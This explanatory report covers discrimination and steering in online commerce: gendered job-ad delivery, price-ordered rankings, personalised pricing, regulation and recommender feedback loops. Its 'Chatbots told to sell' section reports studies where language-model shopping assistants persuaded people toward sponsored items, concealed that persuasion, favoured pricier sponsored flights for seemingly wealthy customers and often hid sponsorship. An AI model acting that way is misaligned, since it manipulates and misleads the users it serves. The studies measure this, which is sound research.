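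The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in job advertisements on Facebook. According to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the Institute said Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over the company.

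France's Défenseur des Droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave it three months to explain how. A fuller version of the report on LexisNexis quotes Meta's response: "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

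In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation that brought the complaint, said Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used age, interests, location and gender to decide who saw which advert. The complainants had also found differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination. Bannor suspects that race and ethnic origin affect delivery too, but Global Witness could measure only gender and age. The American audits could test for race because North Carolina includes it in its public voter records.

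## Ranking that puts dearer products first

Shoppers buy mostly from the top of a page, so an online shop can raise what they spend by reordering its products, without changing any price. In 2014 researchers found price steering, which means showing dearer products first to only some users, on three of 16 American shopping sites, though in the clearest case the site chose those users at random. More recent experiments suggest that an AI assistant's advice can influence a shopper's choice far more than a product's place on the page does.

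### How order affects spending

Suppose a site lists three similar hotels at $300, $200 and $100 a night. Half its customers book the first hotel on the page, 30% the second and 20% the third. Customers spend an average of $230 a night if the site sorts the hotels from most to least expensive (0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.2 × 100), and $170 if it reverses the order.

Real customers consider price too, but they favour hotels listed near the top. Verdict's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012) quotes the head of the travel site Orbitz as saying that half of its customers booked one of the first five hotels shown and a quarter booked the first. These figures exaggerate the effect of order, because a travel site tries to put the hotels people want at the top.

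The travel site Expedia listed hotels in random order for about a third of the searches in a dataset from November 2012 to June 2013, so in those searches a hotel's position did not depend on its quality. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) found that people still clicked more on hotels near the top. Once they had clicked on a hotel, they were equally likely to book it wherever it had been on the page, so order works by changing which hotels people consider. The 2018 journal version estimates the average effect of one position at $1.92, less than earlier studies without random rankings had found.

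Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used the same data to calculate that moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raises its chance of being booked by 0.104 percentage points. That increase is about 38% of the average chance of 0.27%.

However, dearer hotels gain less from a good position. With other features held at their average, moving up one place adds about 0.013 percentage points to the booking rate of a hotel at the cheap end of the price range, and 0.0025 points at the dear end. If the site earns a fixed percentage of each booking, swapping a cheap hotel for a dear one just below it pays only if

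0.0025 × dear price > 0.013 × cheap price

The expensive hotel would have to cost more than 5.2 times as much. In practice, expensive hotels tend to have other attractions, which raise the benefit of a high position in the ranking. Greminger estimates that even the ranking that earns Expedia the most would put generally appealing hotels first and leave customers better off than Expedia's own ranking did. Other economists, using the same data but a different model of how people search, found a sharper conflict between revenue and customers' interests.

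Expedia's ranking may also reward low prices. Eisfeld collected Expedia's listings from the web and found that hotels got a better position when they cut their prices. A travel site therefore has a motive to steer people towards more expensive rooms, but also a motive not to lose the booking.

### A score for dearest-first order

To detect steering, researchers need to measure how far a page leans towards expensive products. Hannak and colleagues adapted a measure from research on search engines called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It normally gives credit for putting relevant results near the top. They used each product's price in place of its relevance:

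DCG = p₁ + p₂/log₂2 + p₃/log₂3 + … + pₖ/log₂k

nDCG = DCG of the page / DCG of the same products in dearest-first order

Here p₁ is the price of the first product, p₂ the price of the second, and so on. The logarithms give prices less weight further down the page. Listing the three hotels from most to least expensive gives 300 + 200/1 + 100/1.585, or 563.1. Listing them from least to most expensive gives 100 + 200/1 + 300/1.585, or 489.3, so the nDCG of this second order is 489.3/563.1, or about 0.87.

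| Order of prices | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| $300, $200, $100 | 563.1 | 1.00 |
| $200, $300, $100 | 563.1 | 1.00 |
| $300, $100, $200 | 526.2 | 0.93 |
| $100, $200, $300 | 489.3 | 0.87 |

Even listing the cheapest products first scores 0.87 here, so a small difference in nDCG can reflect a large change in the page. The measure also gives the first two places equal weight, because log₂2 is 1, so it can't detect a swap between them, even though products in the top place sell most.

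In the audit, the list ranked from most to least expensive included every product that either the shopper or the control accounts had seen. A page could therefore score higher for containing more expensive products or for putting them first. The evidence of steering is a difference between a user's score and the control's, since a high score alone may mean that the shop's most popular products are expensive.

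### Orbitz and Mac users

*On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* (Mattioli, *Wall Street Journal*, June 2012) made price steering famous. Orbitz had found that Mac users spent $20 to $30 a night more on hotels than Windows PC users, when its average booking was around $100 a night. The company had begun to use this finding in ranking hotels.

The newspaper ran the same searches on both kinds of computer. In Miami Beach, the hotels on the first page were about 11% more expensive on the Mac, and in Baton Rouge 13%. In Las Vegas, Orlando, Philadelphia and Boston, the results were the same on both. In a New York search, the hotels listed on the Mac were more expensive only after the first 20 results.

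Orbitz's executives confirmed that they were experimenting with different offers for Mac and PC users. They said that a given room cost everyone the same, that customers could sort by price, and that a customer's location and history on the site mattered more than the type of computer. According to Stanford CIS's *Orbitz Asks*, the company told another newspaper that the different offers appeared only on a "recommendations for you" screen, which people saw after clicking on a hotel. That is hard to reconcile with the *Journal*'s account of first-page results.

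Under Orbitz's ranking, a student with a second-hand Mac who wanted the cheapest clean room would have had to look further down the page than a student with a PC, and would have had no reason to suspect it. Orbitz could argue that it was showing people what they wanted, since Mac users were also 40% more likely to book a four- or five-star hotel, but an average is a poor guide to what one customer wants. Hannak and colleagues report that Orbitz dropped the practice after a month.

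### What 300 shoppers saw

Hannak and colleagues tested ten general retailers and six travel sites in the spring of 2014. They left out Amazon because it hosts so many separate sellers. In the first part of the study, 100 people searched retailers, 100 searched for hotels and 100 searched for rental cars, all from their own browsers. Each search went through the team's computer in Boston, which sent two identical searches without cookies at the same time. The results of those two searches served as the twin control, and routing every search through one location kept differences between cities from affecting the results.

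The team found personalisation on nine of the 16 sites (four retailers and five travel sites). Much of it had no clear connection with price. Newegg, Sears, Walmart and Priceline put products in a different order for real users than for the controls, but only Sears's order was related to price, and it put cheaper products nearer the top for real users.

Prices for the same product differed less often. On most sites fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but Home Depot, Sears and several travel sites had more. Where differences were common enough to analyse, real users saw higher prices than the controls on average, sometimes by hundreds of dollars. One hotel room cost $633 for a participant and $565 for both controls.

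Between 2% and 12% of participants, depending on the site, saw inconsistent prices on more than 0.5% of products. Many of them did so on several sites, which suggests that the sites were responding to something these people had in common. The researchers ruled out browser and operating system but couldn't identify the shared trait. The cookies were strings of random characters, so the researchers couldn't learn anything about a person's history from them.

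### What triggered the differences

To find causes, the team built fake accounts that differed in one respect at a time: whether they were logged in, their operating system, their browser, and what they had clicked on or bought. To create purchase histories, it booked a hotel room every night for a week without paying in advance, then cancelled. One account booked the most expensive room available, averaging $329 a night, and another booked the cheapest, averaging $108.

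Most of these tests found nothing. None of the traits affected rental cars. The effects that the team did find were on seven hotel and retail sites:

| Site | Trigger | Effect on order | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia and Hotels.com | Random test group | Dearer hotels nearer the top for some groups | None found |
| Home Depot | Mobile browser | Dearer products | About 6% of prices differed on Android, by $0.41 on average |
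| Priceline | Clicking on or booking cheap hotels | Very different order, unrelated to price | None found |
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logging in | Small changes, unrelated to price | About 5% of hotels were cheaper, by $12 on average |
| Travelocity | Safari on an iPhone | Very different order, unrelated to price | About 5% of hotels were cheaper, by about $15 |

Three of the sites in the table therefore lowered prices for the group they singled out. Cheaptickets and Orbitz, which belonged to the same company, labelled their discounts "Members Only". Travelocity gave iPhone users no sign that they were getting a lower price, and people on other devices could not know that they were paying more.

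Priceline's result is the most direct test of whether a shop learns how much someone is willing to pay. The site ordered hotels differently for accounts that had chosen cheap rooms, but accounts that had chosen expensive rooms got much the same page as those with no history. It did not steer either group by price. However, the accounts had only a week of bookings, and a site could respond differently to years of them.

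Home Depot steered people by device, which is closer to the Orbitz case. In one test, the products shown to desktop users had an average price of $120, while those shown to smartphone users averaged $230, according to Science News (2014). The two groups' results hardly overlapped on most days, but were identical on a few. Hannak and colleagues thought the shop might have built its mobile site separately, without intending to steer anyone, but smartphone users who bought from the top of the page would still have faced the higher prices.

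### Expedia's random groups

The researchers discovered Expedia's test groups because their controls seemed to fail. The control account never got the same results as the account set up identically to it, yet some accounts with different browsers matched perfectly, day after day. The team suspected an A/B test that stored each visitor's group in a cookie. If so, an account that deleted its cookies after every search should keep changing groups, and it did. It was placed in the first group 62% of the time, the second 21% and the third 9%, and the remaining results matched none of them.

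The first two groups saw more expensive hotels nearer the top than the third group did. According to Northeastern University, Expedia confirmed to the researchers that it ran extensive tests of this kind. Expedia denied charging people different prices for rental cars, but the researchers rechecked their data and stood by that finding. Christo Wilson, who led the study, told Science News that the tests may have helped the company learn whether people book more expensive hotels when they see them first.

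This is steering, but it doesn't support the claim that Expedia singled out people who could be made to pay more, because a wealthy customer and a poor one had the same chance of landing in each group. Any harm was also less lasting than harm from a profile built from someone's past purchases, since Expedia reshuffled the groups after about three weeks in April.

It is also unclear who was steered. If the account that deleted its cookies is representative, about 83% of visitors were in the groups that saw more expensive hotels at the top, so one could equally say that Expedia steered a small minority towards cheaper ones.

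The larger risk is that, after the test, the company can give everyone the ranking that led one group to spend more. Spending would rise, but a twin control would not detect the cause because everyone would see the same ranking. An auditor would need to compare the site's order with some independent standard, such as how well the hotels suit the people searching.

The audit measured what sites displayed, so it can't show whether anybody spent more. It covered only American users in spring 2014, and the researchers warned that the sites could change their algorithms at any time. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to what the same shops do now.

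### Sponsored products and a marketplace's own

Hannak and colleagues did not examine sponsored listings, which can favour a product for reasons unrelated to the shopper or the price. In 2012 Orbitz reserved its top results for hotels that paid for the position. According to Ursu, Expedia auctioned certain positions, and hotels bid for searches by destination and travel date. Everyone who makes the same search may see the same sponsored hotel, and the order is then commercial but not personalised.

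A site's most profitable product also may not be its most expensive. Hotels pay travel sites commissions of 10% to 25%, according to Ursu. A $200 room at 25% would earn the site $50, while a $300 room at 10% would earn it $30. A marketplace that sells its own brand alongside other companies' products has a similar incentive to favour certain products, because it keeps the whole margin on its own. Price-based nDCG would miss both kinds of favouritism. Researchers could use the site's profit in the formula instead of the price, but outsiders seldom know what that profit is.

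Paid placement may have only a modest effect by itself. In a study by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, American e-book readers searched a catalogue of real books and chose one to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, and moved two of them to the top of each page of ten. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, not significantly more than the 20% expected by chance.

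That is close to what we would expect from the hotel data. In Greminger's estimates, moving up one place in the list increases an average hotel's bookings by roughly 3%. The two sponsored books were four places above the middle of the page on average, so the same effect would raise their share from 20% to about 22%.

### Chatbots told to sell

The same experiment shows that a chatbot can have a much larger effect. Salvi and colleagues gave other participants a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading language models. Some assistants only displayed the sponsored books first, while others had instructions to persuade people to choose them. In all, 2,012 people took part in January and February 2026.

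| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| First in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made no significant difference to what people chose. Playing down the other books seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored ones. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the others or described them flatly. These results about tactics are correlations, because the tactics were left to the models.

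It is less clear how much this harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no more expensive on average, and nobody was spending their own money. The study is strong evidence that an assistant can steer a choice, but it does not show whether people would pay more.

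*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants for simulated customers. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

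Somewhat like Orbitz, the models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 64.1% of the time on average when details in the request, such as the customer's occupation, suggested wealth, compared with 48.6% for customers who seemed poor. Orbitz's more expensive hotels may have been better, but the sponsored flight gave customers nothing extra for the money. In a related test, customers asked to book a cheaper airline. When the models brought up the sponsored one anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights.

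Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on 12 models, ten of which were not in the original test. Those ten, all with openly available weights, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, and for two OpenAI models it fell from 53.0% to zero. Asking for a table is an easy defence for shoppers who suspect a problem, though Salvi and colleagues' participants rarely suspected one. Such measurements can also be unreliable. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that graded the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the measured rate was 4.7%.

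Both flight studies gave the models a reason to favour a sponsor, so they show what assistants would do under such instructions, not what companies now tell them to do. The question matters because the chatbots people use are influential. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to them in September 2026. When recommending products, ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79% of answers, against 7% for Google's Gemini. OpenAI had extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets the month before. *Straight to the Product* (2026) reports that people go on to view the products named in the answers they receive, and that a recommendation raises visits to a shop far more than a mention does.

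An assistant could also steer people before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates an assistant that asks mainly about the features on which a sponsored product does well. For example, if the sponsored laptop has good battery life, the assistant asks about battery life and never about weight. The customer answers truthfully, and the system that picks the laptop has no information about the sponsor, but it can choose a laptop that suits the customer less well. An auditor who checked only the final ranking for a paid boost would not find one.

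## Different prices for the same product

Cinemas practise price discrimination openly when they charge students less than other customers for the same film. Online, a seller can base the price on what it knows about each visitor. Companies and American regulators call this personalised pricing, while many critics call it surveillance pricing. Under dynamic pricing, by contrast, the price changes with demand or the time of day, but everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price.

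Researchers have often found online prices that vary by place, and the largest recent study found a grocery platform testing several prices at once. There is much less public evidence that sellers tailor prices to individuals.

### How a seller estimates what someone will pay

A shop can't observe the most that a customer would pay, but it can estimate this from how similar people respond to different prices. It shows randomly chosen prices to a large number of visitors and records who buys. A model then estimates q(p, x), the probability that a customer with traits x buys at price p. If the product costs c to supply, the shop offers each customer the price that maximises

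expected profit = (p − c) · q(p, x)

Suppose a subscription costs nothing to supply and the seller tests prices of $40 and $60. Among regular customers, 50% buy at $40 and 40% buy at $60, so the seller earns an average of $20 per regular customer at the lower price and $24 at the higher one. Among new customers, 50% buy at $40 but only 20% buy at $60, so the averages are $20 and $12. The seller therefore earns the most by charging regular customers $60 and new customers $40. If it had equal numbers of each and had to charge everyone the same price, it would choose $40.

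If a seller charges regular customers $60 for a subscription and newcomers $40, the regulars pay more because they are loyal. The seller can get the same result by listing the subscription at $60 and sending newcomers a $20 coupon, which most people would call a discount.

### Two buyers

Economists measure a buyer's gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most the buyer would have paid and the actual price. A personalised price can raise or lower this surplus, depending on what the seller would otherwise have charged.

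Suppose a seller offers Ana and Ben an e-book that costs nothing to supply. The seller knows the most each buyer would pay and charges a dollar less to be safe. Ana would pay up to $10, and the table shows what happens for two values of Ben's maximum.

| | Ben would pay up to $6 | Ben would pay up to $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $5, and both buy | $9, and only Ana buys |
| Profit at that price | $10 | $9 |
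| Total consumer surplus | $6 | $1 |
| Personal prices for Ana and Ben | $9 and $5 | $9 and $3 |
| Profit with personal prices | $14 | $12 |
| Total consumer surplus | $2 | $2 |

In the first case, personal pricing makes Ana pay $4 more and Ben gains nothing. In the second, Ben can afford a book he would otherwise have gone without, and Ana pays the same as before. Profit rises in both cases, so a seller's enthusiasm for personal prices doesn't show whether its customers gain.

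### An experiment with real customers

The best-known field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, a job site that charges businesses to advertise vacancies. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) describes two experiments there. The first used randomised prices to train a model of demand, and the second tested the model's predictions on other customers.

For every $100 of expected profit at the company's old price, the most profitable single price would have earned about $155 and personal prices about $186. Total consumer surplus was lower with personal prices than with the most profitable single price, yet over 60% of customers were better off. This can happen when the minority loses more in total than the majority gains. For example, if three customers save $20 each and two pay $40 more each, the group is $20 worse off.

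Whether personalised pricing is harmful depends partly on who benefits. Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* found that it might raise consumer welfare by some measures that give extra weight to equality. The paper's simulations also showed that more detailed data could raise or lower consumer surplus, so limiting the seller's data doesn't reliably protect buyers.

The 60% of customers who gained did so relative to the most profitable single price, as *Is a Fair Price the Same Price for All?*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, makes clear. ZipRecruiter had not been charging that price. Dubé and Misra attribute the 55% rise in profit to market power the company had not been using, which suggests that its old price was lower. Presumably, fewer customers would have gained compared with what they had actually been paying. The surplus figures are also estimates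 from a demand model, because nobody can observe what a customer would have paid.

A second estimate is less favourable to consumers. Sagl, who inferred price sensitivity from recorded transactions, also found that personalised prices would raise profits by around 19% compared with a uniform price. These prices would increase the combined gain of sellers and consumers but harm consumers on average.

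### Prices that differ by place

Online shops can vary prices by a visitor's location, which they can estimate without knowing anything about the visitor's habits. *Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet* (Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2012) compared prices from computers in several countries and found that some shops charged more in some places than in others. It found no sign that prices depended on the browser or operating system. In a 2013 follow-up, *Crowd-assisted search for price discrimination in e-commerce*, volunteers used a browser extension to check prices from their own computers, and the gaps were commonly 10–30%. Taxes, licences and the cost of doing business also vary between countries, so these gaps don't prove that shops were exploiting richer customers.

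*Websites Vary Prices, Deals Based on Users' Information*, a December 2012 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the office supplier Staples was selling the same stapler online for $15.79 to some Americans and $14.29 to others. Customers tended to see the lower price if a rival's shop was within about 20 miles. Areas that got the discount also had higher average incomes, so pricing that was apparently based on competition resulted in higher prices for poorer areas.

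Pricing by location can also produce racial differences in price. The test-preparation company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring package, depending on the customer's postcode. Angwin, Mattu and Larson (2015) calculated in *The Tiger Mom Tax*, a ProPublica investigation, that Asian customers were nearly twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price. The company said it set prices by region according to costs and competition. The findings are consistent with that explanation, but Asian families in expensive postcodes paid more whatever the reason.

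*Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2021), the largest study of this type, used data on about 100 million ride-hailing trips that companies had to report to the city of Chicago. Fares were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents and in those with more poverty, with a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations for each. Fares were also higher in neighbourhoods with younger and better-educated residents.

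These are correlations between fares and neighbourhoods. The data don't identify riders, so they can't show that two people on the same corner would have been quoted different fares. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* notes that ride-hailing companies already adjust prices frequently to balance supply and demand. A shortage of drivers in poorer areas could therefore produce the same pattern. This would still burden residents, but a ban on personalised prices would not remove the burden.

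*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New York's city council cited a whistleblower who said a major ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. This is one person's testimony, and Smalley writes that public evidence of such pricing is limited, although many people think grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies use it widely.

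### The Instacart tests

Instacart is an American company that delivers groceries from other companies' shops or prepares them for collection. In September 2025, Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union asked volunteers to fill identical Instacart baskets at the same time. The three organisations published the results that December as *Same Cart, Different Price*.

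Each of the five tests used a different Safeway or Target shop. In four of them, volunteers joined by video call, added 18 to 20 specified items to their baskets and took screenshots. In the fifth, they sat together in a room about a mile from the shop. Volunteers in the Safeway tests chose collection so that delivery could not affect their prices. Of 437 volunteers, 193 supplied records complete enough to use.

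About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and for those the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. The largest gap on any item was 23%. Across whole baskets the differences partly cancelled out:

| Shop | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
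| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington, first shop | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington, second shop | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative gives the average gap as about 7%, slightly more than the simple average of these five.

Shoppers fell into distinct groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for each item in the basket. Saint Paul had seven such groups. One would expect this if the company had assigned people to groups and given each group its own price list.

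The researchers found that age, race, gender, income and how often people had used Instacart before did not explain the prices they saw. People in the Washington meeting room saw different prices, so their location can't have been the reason. The study is therefore evidence of price experiments, but it does not show that Instacart fitted prices to individuals.

The sample was large enough to give this null result some weight. With 193 people split into two equal groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If basket totals span 7%, their standard deviation can be at most 3.5%, so the researchers would probably have noticed if, for example, the older half of the shoppers had paid 1.4% more. They could more easily have missed higher prices charged to a small minority. The researchers asked about past use only in the Target tests, and they had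 no record of people's searches or browsing. The volunteers came largely from Consumer Reports' members and had to manage a video call, screenshots and shopping at once, so they were not typical Americans.

A smaller check in November, with 88 volunteers and two products, found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market.

### Whether it costs a family $1,200 a year

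A possible cost of about $1,200 a year for a household of four drew the most attention. Instacart estimates that four adults each spend $363 a month on groceries, or $17,424 a year together, and 7% of that is $1,220.

But 7% is the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. A household would pay $1,200 more than another only if it got the highest total every week while the other got the lowest, and both bought all their groceries from shops that were running tests. If Instacart reshuffled the groups from time to time, each household's higher and lower totals would tend to even out.

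The published shares of people who saw each total allow a rough estimate of a typical shopper's extra cost. In North Canton, 13% saw the highest total, 21% saw $87.91 and nearly all the rest saw less than $85. The average was about $86, or 2% above the lowest total, and a 2% difference would come to around $350 a year. In Seattle, only 8% got the lowest total, and the average was at least 4% above it.

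Even those figures hold only if everyone would have got the lowest price without the test. Instacart said most customers see the standard price. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89. If that was the standard price, the other 38% got a discount. In North Canton, most people saw one of the two lowest totals, which suggests that a minority there paid extra. Prices collected on a single day can't show how much anyone lost, because there are no earlier prices to compare them with.

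The longer-term cost could be larger, because a seller can apply what it learns from a test to everyone once the test is over, as with Expedia's random hotel rankings. Instacart bought the pricing company Eversight in 2022 and advertised that its software could raise a grocer's sales by 1–3% and its "incremental margins" by 2–5%.

The study also found that shoppers at one Washington Safeway saw different crossed-out "original" prices for the same bottle of ketchup, a practice that is harder to defend as research into prices. Everyone could buy the ketchup for $4.99, but the "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the discount looked larger to some shoppers than to others.

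### Instacart's reply

Instacart called the tests "limited, short-term, and randomized". It said that ten retailers used them, that retailers controlled their own prices, and that the tests used no personal or demographic data. It added that food brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts or promotional offers. A discount for selected people is effectively a personal price, and tests of shelf prices would not detect it.

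Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge, and that it had been testing how large the charge should be.

On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study appeared, Instacart ended retailers' price tests on its platform. It told customers that the tests had "missed the mark" for some of them. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that the company still lets retailers and brands test promotions and discounts.

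### What pricing companies offer

Regulators can demand documents that outside researchers never see. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools and advice to explain their products. The *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025) gives FTC staff's first impressions, based on documents from Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey and three specialist firms.

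Together the six suppliers had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothes shops, car rental companies and online casinos. Some of their tools used past sales to set prices for a whole group of shops. Others could divide customers into segments, reorder a shop's search results or estimate one person's sensitivity to price. The available data included location, past purchases, mouse movements and whether someone had left an item in a basket without buying it. Several suppliers claimed that their tools increased revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed that their tools increased profit margins by 1–4%.

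The 250 client companies bought many different tools, and some suppliers disputed that theirs set individual prices at all, so the figure is not a count of companies setting personal prices. The report's most striking cases are also hypothetical. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and shows more expensive baby thermometers first. In another, a pharmacy withholds a promotion from regular customers because they would buy anyway, which is the same logic as the $60 subscription.

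Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the commission's Republican minority, made this objection at the time. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he complained of "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" and accused the majority of rushing to publish before Donald Trump took office. The staff themselves had written that their work on price effects was unfinished. The documents are good evidence of what sellers could do and why they might do it, but they don't show what any customer paid.

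Under Ferguson's chairmanship, the FTC has since sought information directly from sellers, ordering nine companies to provide it on 28 October (*FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry*, 2026). James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, lists them as Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. They have 45 days from receiving the orders to describe the data and methods they use to set prices and, where relevant, drivers' pay. The orders do not allege any lawbreaking, and the FTC has set no public date for its findings. The inquiry could still provide a record of which personal data went into a price, which outside studies have lacked.

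### Disclosure rules

New York was the first state to require a warning. Since November 2025, with some exemptions, a business there that uses personal data to set a price has had to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative points out that customers can't tell from the notice which data the business used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. Someone about to receive a discount might leave the shop because of the notice. In January 2026 the state's attorney general told Instacart that its notice was too hard to find because customers had to click on fine print to reach it.

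The FTC proposed a similar approach for the whole country on 19 August 2026. According to its draft policy statement, a business that personalises prices without saying so may be deceiving customers, because people who see a listed price expect everyone else to see the same one. The draft's examples include a hotel that charges more to someone travelling to a funeral and a ride-hailing company that charges more to someone without a competitor's app, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The draft would have sellers disclose the basis for the price and the types of data used, which is more than New York's notice requires (*New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill*, 2026). Congress has not given the FTC the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. The statement had not been finalised by mid-November.

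### Bans and their exceptions

Maryland went further in April 2026 with a law on grocery prices that took effect in October. In *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me*, the law firm Steptoe calls it the first American ban on surveillance pricing. Smalley reports that by November New Jersey and Connecticut also had bans, and that Seattle had become the first city with one. New York's state legislature passed a bill in June, but the governor had not signed it.

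Other bills have stalled or been narrowed. In Colorado, the sponsors of a 2025 bill to ban personalised prices and wages asked a committee not to advance it after businesses objected. In California, a committee limited a bill covering all businesses to grocers that use personal information to raise prices in 2025, and its sponsor postponed it to 2026. In August 2026 a Californian legislator was still trying to get restrictions to the governor before the session ended, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*.

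New York City's council approved its own ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. The bill was awaiting the mayor's signature on 14 November and takes effect a year after becoming law. It bars businesses from using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same product, even if they tell the customer they are doing so. Penalties are up to $1,000 per violation.

A seller can present any personal price as a discount from a high list price, so the effect of such a law depends on its exceptions. The city's bill allows loyalty schemes to reward past purchases, but only if customers opt in and the business doesn't combine that history with other personal data. A shop may give discounts to students or veterans who identify themselves, but may not infer who belongs to those groups. The bill also exempts insurance and pricing based on credit reports.

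The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that commented on the FTC's draft, argues that many retailers personalise prices to charge some people less. It suggests comparing each price with the retailer's real internal baseline. That would distinguish a discount from a disguised increase, if the regulator could verify the baseline.

If Instacart described its tests accurately, the city's ban would not appear to cover them, because random assignment uses no personal data. The ban could cover an older practice such as Staples' if the shop inferred a visitor's location from data linked to their device. The bill would also help outsiders tell the two practices apart, because businesses that use surveillance pricing or offer the permitted discounts would have to let customers ask which personal data they considered in setting a price, and how.

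## Popularity feedback loops and whom they disadvantage

People can't click on something they never see, so a recommender that learns from clicks tends to favour what it has already shown. This feedback loop can turn a small early lead into a lasting one, even if the leading item is no better than its rivals. The loop is easy to reproduce in simulations, but evidence from working platforms is scarcer and more mixed.

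### How a small lead grows

Suppose two equally good songs have 60 and 40 past clicks. A music service puts the leader in the top slot, which everyone sees, and the other song in a slot that half of users see. Each round brings 1,000 users, and 10% of the people who see a song click on it. In the first round the leader gains 100 clicks and the other song 50. The totals are now 160 and 90, so the leader's share of clicks has risen from 60% to 64%. After ten rounds the totals are 1,060 and 540, which gives the leader about 66%.

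| Clicks at the start | Leader's share after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 60% | 66% |
| 60 and 40 | 64% | 66% |
| 90 and 10 | 76% | 68% |

The leading song's share approaches two-thirds from any starting point, because the top slot has twice as many viewers. The final outcome depends on which song was ahead when the service first ranked them, which a single click could decide, and hardly at all on the size of that lead.

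The second song could fall further behind even if it were better. If 15% of the people who saw it clicked, it would gain 75 clicks a round while the leader gained 100. To catch up, it would need a click rate more than twice the leader's.

The service could avoid this mistake by dividing clicks by views, since both songs in the first example have a rate of 10%. This is harder in real systems because they have no record of which items a person noticed. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the loop into collecting data from users, training a model on it, and serving the results. Errors can enter at each stage. People click on the top item partly because it is at the top, a missing click may mean only that the person never saw the item, and the model then gives popular items too much weight. One solution is to show some items at random and learn from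 the responses, though users then get some poor recommendations.

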